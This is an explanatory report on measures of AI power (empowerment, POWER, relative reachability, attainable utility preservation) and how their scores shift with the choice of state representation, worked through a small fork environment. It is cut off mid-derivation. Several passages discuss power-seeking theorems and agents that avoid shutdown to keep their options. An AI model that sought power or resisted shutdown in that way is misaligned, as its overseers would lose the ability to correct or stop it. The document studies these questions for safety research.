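# How empowerment, attainable utility and reachability depend on the way states are represented

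## Three ways to score power, and what a state representation is

In artificial intelligence, a measure of power is a formula that uses a model of an agent and its surroundings to calculate how much the agent could do from its current situation. Artificial life researchers developed an early measure to give simulated organisms a goal when they had no particular task. AI safety researchers later used related formulas to penalize agents for damaging their environment, and to study whether agents with very different goals would all tend to gain power.

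There are three main ways to score an agent's power. The first is to count the states the agent can reach. The second is to measure how much information, in bits, its actions can send to its own sensors. The third is to average how well it could do at each of many different goals.

All of these calculations use a model, which starts with a list of states that someone wrote down. A *state representation* is the choice of which situations the model treats as the same state, which it treats as different states, and what the states are called. For example, a model of a robot in a flat could treat the kitchen as one state, as forty states (one for each floor tile), or as eighty if it also records whether the light is on. This choice may change the power scores even though the kitchen stays the same. If the robot can reach the light switch, the extra forty states may represent a real ability or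 just extra detail in the model, depending on whether anyone cares about the light.

### The model and the fork

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists its five parts: a set of states; a set of actions; a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action; a reward function, which gives the agent a numerical reward at each step; and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include whatever matters about the past.

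A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a state under a policy is the expected total reward from that state on, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ to the power t. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Multiplying this total by 1 − γ gives 1, the reward per step, and some of the formulas below need that rescaling.

Power measures either drop the reward or let it vary. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) begins with a "rewardless MDP", which has only states, actions and transitions. This makes the list of states matter more than usual. When an agent learns to collect one given reward, a superfluous state uses memory and computing time but doesn't change what the best policy earns. Without a fixed reward, there are only the states and the transitions between them to score.

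A very small environment, which this report calls the fork, is enough to try the measures on. The agent begins in a start state with two actions. Left takes it to the end state L, and right takes it to the end state R. Both moves always succeed, and once the agent is in L or R, it stays there whatever it does.

An agent may not sense the full state of the world. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) therefore uses one variable for the state of the environment and another for the state of the agent's sensor. A sensor here is a function from the state of the world to a reading. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), it is a matrix that picks out the components of the state that the agent seeks to control. In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), it is a map from the states to a finite list of outputs, such as a single position coordinate,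 with the finer variables hidden. At the fork, we assume for now that the sensor shows exactly which of the three states the agent is in.

### Where the agent can go

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define how reachable a state y is from a state x as

reach(x, y) = max over policies of E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y, and E stands for the average over chance events. The discount rate here is a separate setting from the one for rewards. A state that takes longer to reach scores lower, a state the agent can never reach scores 0, and every state scores 1 from itself. With γ = 1 the delay stops mattering, and the formula reduces to the highest probability with which the agent can ever get to y.

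At the fork, L and R both have an undiscounted reachability of 1 from the start. From L, R and the start both have a reachability of 0. So the agent can reach two end states from the start but only one from L.

A plain count is less informative when actions have random outcomes. Suppose the floor is slippery and one attempt in ten sends the agent through the wrong door. The agent can still end up in either place, so the count stays at two, but the reachability of L drops to 0.9. If each action leads to either door with equal chance, the count is still two, but the agent has no control over where it ends up.

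### How much the agent can signal to itself

Empowerment handles the slippery floor by measuring influence in bits. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) sought a quantity that an organism could pursue whatever its task, and that would capture the options both available and visible to it. Salge and colleagues illustrate the intuition with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they form this preference without comparing whole lives with and without one.

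The formula needs a little information theory. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty. If a variable Y takes the value y with probability p(y), its entropy in bits is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally likely outcomes have 2. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47, because an observer can mostly guess the result. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing, X, shrinks the uncertainty about another thing, Y:

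I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y | X) is the average entropy that Y still has for someone who knows X. Now let X be a signal that a sender puts into a noisy line, and Y what comes out at the other end. How much Y reveals about X depends on how often the sender uses each signal. The channel capacity of the line is the largest mutual information that any pattern of use can produce.

In empowerment the agent's actions are the signal and its later sensor reading is what comes out. With a horizon of n steps, the empowerment of a state s is

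E_n(s) = max over p(a₁ … aₙ) of I(A₁ … Aₙ ; Sₙ), starting from s,

where p(a₁ … aₙ) is a probability distribution over sequences of n actions and Sₙ is the sensor reading after the last of them. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* describes the same quantity as the most information that an agent can inject from its actuators into its sensors by way of the environment.

At the fork with n = 1, if the agent goes left nine times in ten, the outcome has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The action determines the outcome, so the mutual information is also 0.47 bits. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the agent uses both actions equally often, so the start state has an empowerment of 1 bit. On the slippery floor, using both actions equally often still makes L and R equally likely, but knowing the action leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, so empowerment falls to 0.53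 bits. On the floor where each action leads to L or R with equal probability, empowerment is zero.

The agent never has to behave like the even mix. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calls the maximising behaviour a device for scoring the state, not a prediction of what anyone will do. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) distinguish potential from effective empowerment. Potential empowerment is the capacity, the control an agent could have from a state. Effective empowerment is the mutual information that one particular way of behaving achieves. They warn that people sometimes confuse the two, and that many methods for learning skills maximise effective empowerment. From here on, "empowerment" means potential empowerment.

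When chance plays no part, the capacity turns into a count. Salge and colleagues derive this, and Ji and colleagues give a short proof. In a deterministic world the action sequence fixes the final reading, so H(Sₙ | A₁ … Aₙ) is zero and the mutual information is simply the entropy of the final reading. A variable with k possible values has an entropy of at most log₂ k, which it attains when all k are equally likely. The agent can arrange that: for each reachable reading it picks one action sequence that leads there, and it uses the chosen sequences equally often. So

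E_n(s) = log₂ (number of sensor states the agent can be in after n steps).

The first demonstration of empowerment used a maze in which an agent can step north, east, south or west or stay put, and its sensor shows which square it is on. Five steps allow 5⁵ = 3,125 action sequences, but with no wall nearby they lead to only 61 different squares. Sequences that end in the same sensor reading count only once, so five-step empowerment there is log₂ 61, or about 5.9 bits. Nearby walls lower this figure.

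The agent starts at the fork, which scores 1 bit at every horizon because the agent cannot leave L or R, so there are two possible readings after any number of steps. L and R each score log₂ 1 = 0. Salge and colleagues point out that a score of zero means the agent has no influence on the world that it can perceive. It might still be changing things that its sensor does not register.

In noisy worlds no counting formula is available, so one computes the capacity numerically, usually with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. The algorithm starts with all action sequences equally likely, shifts probability towards those whose outcomes differ most from the average, and repeats until the capacity estimate converges.

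The choice of horizon n can matter a good deal. Turner and colleagues, comparing empowerment with their own measure, give a small environment in which a state's empowerment depends on whether n is even or odd, so it does not converge as n grows. They also give two environments whose starting states have equal empowerment at every horizon, although the agent can choose an early state and a later destination independently in only one of them. The definition does not capture this difference because it uses only the last reading. Turner and colleagues accept that treating the whole path through the states as the output could fix this. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* uses such a definition, and also lets each action depend on what the agent has observed so far, whereas the original definition fixes the whole action sequence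 in advance.

### How well the agent could do at many goals

A philosopher might say that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. POWER, the measure that Turner, Smith and colleagues propose, puts that into an MDP by letting a reward function stand for a goal. Let V(s) be the value of state s under the best policy for a reward function r. Then

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − r(s)],

where the average E now runs over reward functions from some distribution, the reward prior. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains the formula as a first attempt with two repairs. The first attempt is the plain average of V(s), the expected value of behaving optimally. That average includes the reward of the state the agent already occupies, over which it has no control, so the formula subtracts r(s). It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, and the factor (1 − γ)/γ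 prevents that.

To score the fork, let each state's reward be an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. This is one prior among many, and POWER can change a great deal with the prior. For a given draw, the best policy walks to whichever end state pays more and collects that reward for ever:

V(start) = r(start) + γ/(1 − γ) × max(r(L), r(R)).

Subtracting r(start) and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves max(r(L), r(R)), so the POWER of the start is the expected value of the larger of two uniform draws. The chance that both draws fall below x is x², so the larger draw averages 2/3. In general, the largest of k draws averages k/(k + 1). An agent already at L has only one draw, r(L), so its POWER is 1/2. These figures hold for every γ.

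POWER and empowerment are both higher at the start than at L, but their scales differ. An agent with no choices has an empowerment of 0 and, under this prior, a POWER of 1/2. With k doors, empowerment is log₂ k and keeps growing as k increases, whereas POWER approaches 1. On the slippery floor, the agent gets the better end state nine times in ten and the worse one otherwise, so its POWER is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.63.

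POWER also counts every policy that exists, including ones the agent could never find. Turner and colleagues note that some policy would have a person buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to conclude that the person has the power to win. They offer a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows for each goal, instead of the best one that exists. The scores above use the standard definition, which assumes that the agent can always find the optimal policy.

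### Charging for lost options

Two further measures turn the same ideas into penalties. Designers give an agent a task and reduce its reward whenever it changes what it will be able to do later. This is meant to prevent side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase as it crosses a room, without the designers having to list every object the robot must not break.

A penalty for change compares the present state with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can affect what the agent does. Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines in small gridworlds. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry person. When relative reachability penalized departures from the starting state, agents took the dish off the belt to prevent the irreversible event of somebody eating it. In another, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. Some penalties that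 compared the present with a world in which the agent had never acted led it to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step, a comparison it introduced. This requires a do-nothing action, which the fork lacks, so we add one that lets the agent wait at the start. Because nothing at the fork moves unless the agent does, all three baselines are the start state on the agent's first move.

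Relative reachability charges the agent for making states harder to reach than they would be from the baseline state b. If the agent is now in state s, the charge is

d(s; b) = average over all states x of max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0).

Krakovna and colleagues improved on a simpler penalty, 1 − reach(s, b), which measures how hard it is to return to the baseline. This penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine others. Relative reachability averages over all states, so the penalty grows with the damage. They also considered penalizing a fall in empowerment, but noted that the number of options can stay the same if the agent destroys one and creates another. Relative reachability avoids this problem because it measures the loss for each state separately.

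Suppose the agent goes left and the discount rate is 1, so delays don't matter. From the baseline it could reach all three states (the start, L and R), but from L it can reach only L. The start and R each contribute a loss of 1 and L contributes nothing, so the penalty is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3. By symmetry, the penalty for going right is also 2/3.

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, compares values where relative reachability compares access. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes the hope behind it: an agent that keeps its ability to pursue random goals will probably also keep its ability to pursue the correct one, which its designers may have failed to write down. The designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions. For auxiliary reward i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally for that reward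 from then on. The AUP penalty is

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, wait)|,

with the sum running over the auxiliary set. The bars make gains cost as much as losses. An agent that dodges its own shutdown gains the ability to pursue nearly all of its auxiliary goals, and the designers want to charge for that too. In Turner and colleagues' gridworld experiments the auxiliary rewards were random numbers attached to states, thirty sets of them by default, and as few as five were enough.

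For the fork, suppose there is a single auxiliary reward, again drawn independently and uniformly for each state, and γ is close to 1. Multiplying the penalty by 1 − γ expresses it per step. If the agent goes left, it receives r(L) at every later step, which averages 1/2. If it waits, it can still settle in the best of three states, including the start, and the largest of three draws averages 3/4. Since the best of the three is never worse than r(L), the expected penalty for going left is 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4. Going right has the same expected penalty.

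That figure depends on both the rescaling and the auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the total value of doing nothing, so that the size of the auxiliary rewards does not matter. This makes the expected penalty at the fork 1/3. If we instead replace the random reward with three simple ones, each worth 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere, and average the three penalties per step, the penalty for going left is 2/3, the same as under relative reachability. Turner and colleagues treat relative reachability as a special case of attainable utility, and Krakovna and colleagues do so under certain conditions.

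The do-nothing action also affects the other measures, because it adds the start as a third place where the agent can choose to be.

| Score | Fork with two actions | Fork with a do-nothing action |
|---|---|---|
| End states within reach | 2 | 2 |
| Empowerment of the start | 1 bit | log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits |
| POWER of the start | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Relative reachability charge for either door | no baseline | 2/3 |
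| Expected AUP penalty for either door | no baseline | 1/4 |

### Splitting, merging and relabelling

Everything in the table depends on a diagram with three states. Someone else might have drawn the same situation differently, and there are three basic ways to turn one diagram into another.

*Splitting* replaces one state with several copies that differ in nothing that matters to the agent or the modeller. For example, if the modeller starts recording the wallpaper colour of the room behind the right-hand door, R becomes R-blue and R-green. The copies are *free* if the agent can choose which one it enters, for instance because there are now two right-hand doors, one to a blue room and one to a green room. They are *random* if chance decides, for instance because a decorator tosses a coin before the agent arrives. Splitting R changes some of the scores in the table but not others.

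*Merging*, or coarse-graining, treats several states or observations as one. For example, if a lamp lights up once the agent has gone through either door, a person who watches only the lamp has a model with two states, "still at the start" and "gone". This model merges L and R into "gone".

*Relabelling* renames states, actions or observations one-to-one, so that nothing splits or merges. For example, if someone swaps the signs on the two doors, the rooms stay where they are, but the room that was called L is now called R.

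People who design power measures already treat some kinds of sensitivity as faults. *Conservative Agency* criticizes empowerment for being "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding". Turner's 2022 thesis reworks that passage and objects instead to the arbitrary choice of horizon. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) scores a person's power by the goals that person could reach. It does not identify goals with single end states, partly because such a set of goals "would not behave well under world model refinements", meaning changes that make the model more detailed.

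Relabelling looks like the easy case, since changing a state's label gives nobody a new ability. Merging L and R is harmless if the difference between them doesn't matter, but serious if L is a workshop and R is a prison cell. Splitting R into two rooms that differ only in wallpaper seems harmless for someone who never notices the walls, but a decorator who can choose between a blue room and a green one has a choice worth having. The drawing with two free copies of R is the same in both cases.

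## Deciding what counts as a state before measuring anything

It is best to settle who is modelling the rooms, and why, before computing a score. The modeller can start with the *interface*, the signals that pass between an agent and its surroundings. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines it as two finite sets, one of actions and one of observations, each with at least two members. An agent is then a rule that gives a probability for each action, based on everything that has passed through the interface so far. An environment is a rule that does the same for observations. Swapping the two sets turns every agent into an environment and vice versa, so the modeller has to choose which side to call the agent.

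At the fork, the actions are left and right, and the observations are start, L and R. These observations can also serve as the states, because the current observation and action determine what the agent observes next. In general, the modeller has to choose the state representation, or *state encoding*, separately.

Empowerment also depends on whether the model represents what the agent senses or what its designer knows. Suppose the agent senses only the lamp from the merging example, which turns on no matter which door the agent takes. Both actions then produce the same reading, so the agent's empowerment is 0 bits. A designer with a floor plan would use the room as the output and compute 1 bit for the same agent. Both calculations are correct. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, call the first quantity observation empowerment and the second state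 empowerment. They use the first by default and ask anyone who reports the second to say so.

The action set needs the same care. In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, a command counts as an action only if the agent has the resources for it. If the right-hand door takes a coin and the agent has none, it has one action left and 0 bits of empowerment. The paper also describes a "schedule trap", a toy system in which an outside schedule sets the next state and the agent's actions have no effect. A modeller who treats the schedule as part of the surroundings correctly gets 0 bits, but mistaking it for the agent's action gives 1 bit. At the fork, the schedule could be a guard who pushes the agent through one door or the other, and someone who saw only the agent's movements might think it had chosen.

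### The Pac-Man argument

Turner, who led the work on POWER, argues that modellers have less freedom than all this suggests. He was replying to a critic who pointed out that one end state in a diagram might be a million states that look alike to us. If the agent could choose among them, most reward functions would favour going to one of them. Turner once accepted that this made the theory depend on subjective modelling decisions, but later rejected that view.

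A trained policy is a function built to take a definite kind of input, such as camera images or game screens, and produce a definite kind of output, such as numbers that drive motors. If the agent's next observation depends only on its current observation and action, then its possible observations are the states, and the task's dynamics supply the transition probabilities. The input and output encodings, together with the dynamics, determine the model.

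Turner's example is Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player's character through a maze. Suppose the game stops for good on one final screen when the red ghost takes the last life, while an agent that stays alive can choose among a million other final screens. If each screen gets an independent random reward and the discount rate is close to 1, the ghost's screen is the best one only about one time in a million, so almost every optimal policy avoids the ghost. But if the ghost's screen is replaced with 5 googolplex states that the agent can choose among (a googolplex is 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰), almost every optimal policy runs into the ghost.

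Turner replies that "the red ghost is really 5 googolplex states" is a claim about the encoding, which anyone can check. It is true only if the agent's inputs, and the reward functions defined on them, distinguish 5 googolplex versions of the same defeat. They don't, so the claim is false. Turner concedes that the reward prior must be chosen carefully, because otherwise adding an irrelevant detail to the state, such as an unread blog, could change the scores.

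One reader objected that this only moves the subjective choice to the interface. Somebody could also model Pac-Man with three states: the start, caught by the red ghost, and surviving indefinitely. This model has the same structure as the fork, so its two end states each have a POWER of 1/2 and avoiding the ghost no longer gains the agent any power.

The same reader doubted that a designer would use either extreme. Designers want a simple model they can understand, which favours few states, but they also want an agent that plays well, which requires enough states to capture the differences that matter. The reader expected the reasonable models in between to mostly agree about which actions are power-seeking. This is plausible, but nobody in the exchange tested it.

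Turner answered that the encoding doesn't have to be unique, because the aim is to predict what the agents that people actually build will do. The prediction requires the real dynamics, a probability for each architecture engineers might build, and a distribution over reward functions for each architecture. For example, suppose there is a 90% chance that engineers will give the agent full screens and a 10% chance that they will give it the three-state summary. If 99% of reward functions favour avoiding the ghost with full screens, and 50% do with the summary, the overall probability that the agent's reward function favours avoiding the ghost is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 94%. Turner also thought it plausible that the choice of encoding would make little difference in practice, but did not claim that it would.

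The reader also worried that if checking the encoding meant running the agent to see whether it seeks power, the theory would be useless for deciding whether the agent is safe to run. Turner replied that the encodings and the dynamics are enough for this check, which is a good answer when engineers know both.

### Where the agent begins

Turner's argument assumes that we know which part of the machine is the policy. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, shows that this can be unclear even for a finished program. Programs that learn to play Atari games usually shrink each screen before passing it to a neural network. The program runs identically whether we count the shrinking step as part of the environment or part of the agent. But two screens that shrink to the same image are one state if the step belongs to the environment, and two if it belongs to the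 agent.

Jiang gives a small example of how this affects values. Two situations are equally likely, and the only action gives a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second, so the optimal values are 1 and 0. A learner that can't tell the situations apart faces a single state with an optimal value of 1/2. The expected return of a fixed policy, averaged over the starting situations, is 1/2 in both models, because anyone can estimate it by running the policy and averaging the results. However, optimal policies and their values can change with the boundary, which matters for POWER and the AUP penalty because both are built from optimal values.

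The most extreme boundary Jiang considers puts the machine's entire memory into the state. This includes the pseudo-random number generator that produces the game's apparent chance events, so every transition becomes deterministic. On the slippery floor, the start of the fork had an empowerment of 0.53 bits and a POWER of about 0.63. If a generator decides when the agent slips and the state includes that generator, left and right lead to different rooms with certainty from any given starting state. If the sensor and the rewards still depend only on the room, empowerment rises to 1 bit and POWER to 2/3, even though the agent can't see or exploit the generator.

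Turner's rule would exclude the generator, because the policy never receives it as an input. The rule doesn't settle whether the policy starts before or after the shrinking step. The googolplex claim fails wherever we draw the line around the hardware. The Atari 2600 console has 128 bytes of working memory, which can hold about 10³⁰⁸ different contents, far fewer than a googolplex. So the argument rules out absurd models but leaves several sensible ones.

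### Firms, people and language models

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test for whether something is an agent: it would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm has no policy function for an engineer to inspect, but one that sets prices to maximise profit passes the test, because it would charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe fails, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

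The result of the test depends on what we include in the system. A thermostat doesn't adapt if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues generally count the training process of a game-playing program as an agent, but not the frozen policy it produces. The training process also takes in rewards, so its interface differs from the policy's.

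Passing the test also doesn't give us a list of states or actions. Suppose a firm can charge anything from $1 to $10, and we measure its power by the number of prices it can set. It has 10 options (about 3.3 bits) if we count in whole dollars and 901 (about 9.8 bits) if we count in cents. We can't tell which number is right by looking inside the firm, because its till works in cents while its board may discuss only whole dollars.

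Measuring a person's power usually means relying on somebody else's model. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, want AI systems to protect the power of the people around them. They object that AUP and reachability measures take the agent's perspective and don't measure what humans can do. In their proposal, the AI's world model supplies the states, and a separate model of human behaviour predicts what a person would do in pursuit of each possible goal. A person's power is

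I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where C(g) is the discounted probability that the person attains goal g, and the sum runs over the possible goals. They suggest ζ = 2, which makes reliable options count for more.

Suppose a person at the fork has two possible goals, reaching L and reaching R, and there is no discounting. If the AI expects the person to pick the correct door every time, the person's power score is log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. If it expects the person to confuse the doors one time in ten, the score falls to log₂(0.81 + 0.81), or about 0.70 bits. If it expects the person to go left out of habit whatever the goal, the score is log₂(1 + 0) = 0. The list of states is the same in all three cases, so the list alone isn't enough to reproduce the score.

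*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers, separates the person's view from the robot's. The person acts on their own estimate of the odds, assuming that the robot will take the worst action its promises allow. The score then uses the robot's estimate of how often the person will succeed.

Suppose the robot at the fork has a switch that swaps the corridors behind the two doors, and it has made no promises. Whether a cautious person wants to reach L or R, they can't rely on either door, so the model has them choose at random and succeed half the time. Their power is log₂(1/4 + 1/4) = −1 bit. If the robot promises to leave the switch alone, a fully rational person can always pick the correct door and has 1 bit. The model distinguishes these cases because it treats different histories of promises as different states.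 If a modeller merged those states as irrelevant detail, the model would lose the effect of the promise.

Turner's argument can help identify the AI's model in this case, because engineers built the AI, but we can't use it to check whether the AI has modelled the person well. Two AI systems with different encodings could give the same person different scores, and we can't look up the person's own encoding to decide between them.

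Language model agents act by writing text and using software tools. We can read everything they take in and put out, which might make their empowerment easier to measure. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents an algorithm that approximates effective empowerment from multi-turn conversations. In text games and in realistic web and tool-use tasks, the estimates correlated strongly with average task performance, which suggests they capture something useful about these agents.

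If we treat every distinct text as a separate state, "the door is open" and "the door's open" become two states, and an agent that can write either one is measured as slightly more powerful, even though both sentences mean the same thing. To avoid this, somebody has to decide which texts are equivalent. We could instead define states by the network's internal representations, since its later layers may represent both sentences in the same way. But nobody wrote that encoding down, so researchers would have to work it out from the network itself.

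### Stating the frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same problem affects agency in general. It defines agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and claims that we can measure this capacity only relative to a *reference frame*. A frame specifies where the system's boundary lies, which variables we use to decide whether the system causes its own actions, what counts as having a meaningful goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

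Their examples show why each commitment matters. A person with a stick may act and feel through it, so we could draw the boundary around the person alone or around both. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° behaves as if its goal were 20°, and we need a further principle to dismiss that goal as meaningless. A fixed policy that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if its response to the same input has to change.

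This position overlaps a good deal with Turner's, though it sounds like the opposite, because Turner also makes every prediction relative to an encoding. The main disagreement is about how free the choice of encoding is. Abel and colleagues call it arbitrary, which seems too strong for an engineer predicting what a particular machine will do, since a frame that gets the machine's inputs wrong will predict badly. They themselves suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a way to choose between frames, but they leave the question open. Their case is philosophical so far, with no formal definition of a frame and no proof. Choosing a frame is still the main difficulty for a firm or a person, where we can't learn the encoding from a design.

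Takahashi and Hayashi want to compare how many bits of control different machines get from each joule of energy, and they describe the resulting numbers as relative to a benchmark. Empowerment can be infinite when a noiseless sensor has a continuous range of readings, so they define it at a stated resolution. They require researchers to report that resolution and use the same one for every system they compare. Otherwise one robot could score higher than another just because its readings were divided more finely.

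They also give a checklist for reporting results. Much of it concerns energy, but the items on boundaries, resolution, time horizon and estimation method apply to any power score. The record below combines these items with the choices that changed the scores in the examples above. The right-hand column has enough detail for someone else to recompute the start state's empowerment of 1 bit and its POWER of 2/3.

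| What to record | Entry for the fork |
|---|---|
| Whose power the score measures, and what lies inside the agent | The agent alone; the doors and rooms are outside it |
| Whose model supplies the states | The designer's floor plan |
| Which situations count as the same state, and whether states include clocks, promises or records | Start, L and R; wallpaper ignored; nothing else stored |
| Which actions the agent has and can afford | Left and right, both free; no do-nothing action |
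| What happens after each action, and what is left to chance | Left leads to L and right to R; the agent then stays there; no chance |
| The sensor or output, with its resolution and noise | The exact state, without noise |
| The horizon or discount rate | One step for empowerment; any γ strictly between 0 and 1 for POWER |
| Any goals, reward prior, baseline or model of behaviour | For POWER, independent uniform rewards from 0 to 1 for each state, and optimal behaviour |
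| How the score was computed | Exactly, from the formulas |

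## Testing a measure by splitting one state into copies

The modeller's record for the fork contains the entry "wallpaper ignored". Suppose a second modeller records the wallpaper and draws two right-hand rooms, one blue and one green. If this changes a power score, anyone who relies on the score needs to know how much it changes, in which direction, and whether the change affects a decision. The duplication test checks all three in four steps.

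1. Pick a state, and name a detail of it that you assume matters to nobody.
2. Replace the state with k copies that differ only in that detail. Every copy keeps the original's ways out. For the ways in, either give the agent one action per copy (free copies) or let chance pick the copy (random copies). Note whether the agent can move between copies afterwards.
3. Recompute the score by the same rule as before. If the sensor showed the exact state, it now shows the exact copy. If every state had its own random reward, every copy now has one. If the measure averaged over all states, it now averages over all copies too.
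4. Repeat for a few values of k, and compare both the scores and the rankings of states and actions.

Rankings often matter more than scores. If a new representation adds one bit to the empowerment of every state, an agent that seeks empowerment behaves as before, but if it reverses the order of two actions, the agent acts differently. The size of a penalty can change an agent's behaviour even when the order stays the same, because the agent weighs the penalty against its task reward.

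The test copies states, not actions. Adding nine more right-hand doors that all open into the same room changes neither empowerment nor POWER, because the agent can still end up in only two places. Turner and colleagues give an extreme example of a state with 10 to the power 10¹⁰ actions, all but two of which lead to the same place. POWER counts only three destinations there.

### Copies the agent can choose between

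With free copies, the right-hand side of the fork has k doors, each opening into its own room, and the agent stays in whichever room it enters. The number of reachable end states rises from 2 to k + 1.

The environment is deterministic, so empowerment with a full-state sensor rises from 1 bit to log₂(k + 1) bits when there are k right-hand rooms. That is 1.58 bits for two rooms and 3.17 bits for eight.

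With the same independent uniform rewards as before, POWER is the average of the largest of k + 1 draws, which equals (k + 1)/(k + 2). It rises from 2/3 to 3/4 with two copies and to 9/10 with eight.

An agent already at L keeps its old scores of 0 bits and 1/2, so the start still scores higher than L, now by a wider margin. The prediction of what the agent will do changes more. In the original fork, going right is best for half of all reward functions. After the split, each of the k + 1 end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and k of them are on the right, so going right is best for a share k/(k + 1) of reward functions, or 8/9 with eight wallpapers.

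This share doesn't depend on the distribution being uniform. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) represents ignorance about an agent's goals by a symmetric probability distribution, meaning that swapping the utilities of different outcomes doesn't change a goal's probability. Under any symmetric distribution, ties aside, every outcome on the list has the same chance of being the best one. Symmetry is a reasonable way to avoid favouring any listed outcome when we know nothing about the goals, but it applies only after someone has decided to list the blue room and the green room as two outcomes.

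The theorems by Turner and colleagues about what "most" reward functions favour also depend on how states are represented. The theorems rely on shuffling a reward function's values among the states in every possible way and counting how many of the results favour each action. Suppose a reward function assigns 1 to L and 0 to both right-hand rooms, so the reward doesn't depend on wallpaper. Its shuffled versions put the 1 at L, in the blue room or in the green room. Two of the three therefore favour going right, but each of those two rewards only one colour of wallpaper. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their count gives each shuffled version equal weight, although designers may be more likely to specify some than others.

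Free copies can also reverse a ranking. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) describes an agent whose action sets m binary digits unrelated to a hidden variable in its surroundings. The agent learns nothing about the variable, yet its empowerment over the digits is m bits. The digits have 2^m settings, which amount to 2^m free copies of one situation. If an agent in a workshop can bring about 1,000 different useful results, its empowerment is log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits. If an agent in a prison cell can set ten light switches at once, its empowerment is 10 bits, so the measure ranks the cell above the workshop.

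The same reversal can happen with POWER. In Turner and colleagues' main example, an agent can enter a left-hand room, a right-hand room, or a shutdown state that it can never leave. An agent that can move freely among k states and stay in the best one has a POWER of k/(k + 1). Shutdown is a single state, so its POWER is 1/2. Once the agent is settled in the right-hand room, it has two states to choose from, which gives 2/3. David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, in which the agent can get from any state to any other in one step but can never leave the network. A Dreamland of three states has a POWER of 3/4, more than the right-hand room. If Dreamland is large enough to contain a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies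 that reward functions tend to favour going there.

### Copies that chance chooses between

With random copies, there is again a single right-hand door, but the roll of a k-sided die sets the wallpaper colour. The agent learns the colour only when it arrives, and the colour doesn't change after that.

If there are two colours and the agent uses its two actions equally often, the sensor shows L half the time and each coloured room a quarter of the time. The entropy of the reading is then 1.5 bits, up from 1. But knowing the action still leaves the colour uncertain when the agent goes right, which is 1 bit of uncertainty half the time, or 0.5 bits on average. The mutual information is therefore 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit, as before. With more colours, both terms grow by the same amount, so their difference stays the same. No other mix of actions does better, because two actions can send at most 1 bit.

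*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) gives a more general result of this kind. It divides the state into a part the agent can control and a part it can't, and proves that maximising empowerment over the full state is equivalent to maximising it over the controllable part.

POWER falls instead. Let m be the average reward of the k right-hand rooms, which is what the agent can expect from going right. If r(L) is below m, which happens with probability m, the agent goes right and expects m. Otherwise it goes left and gets r(L). For a given m, the expected value of the better option is

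m × m + (1 − m²)/2 = (1 + m²)/2.

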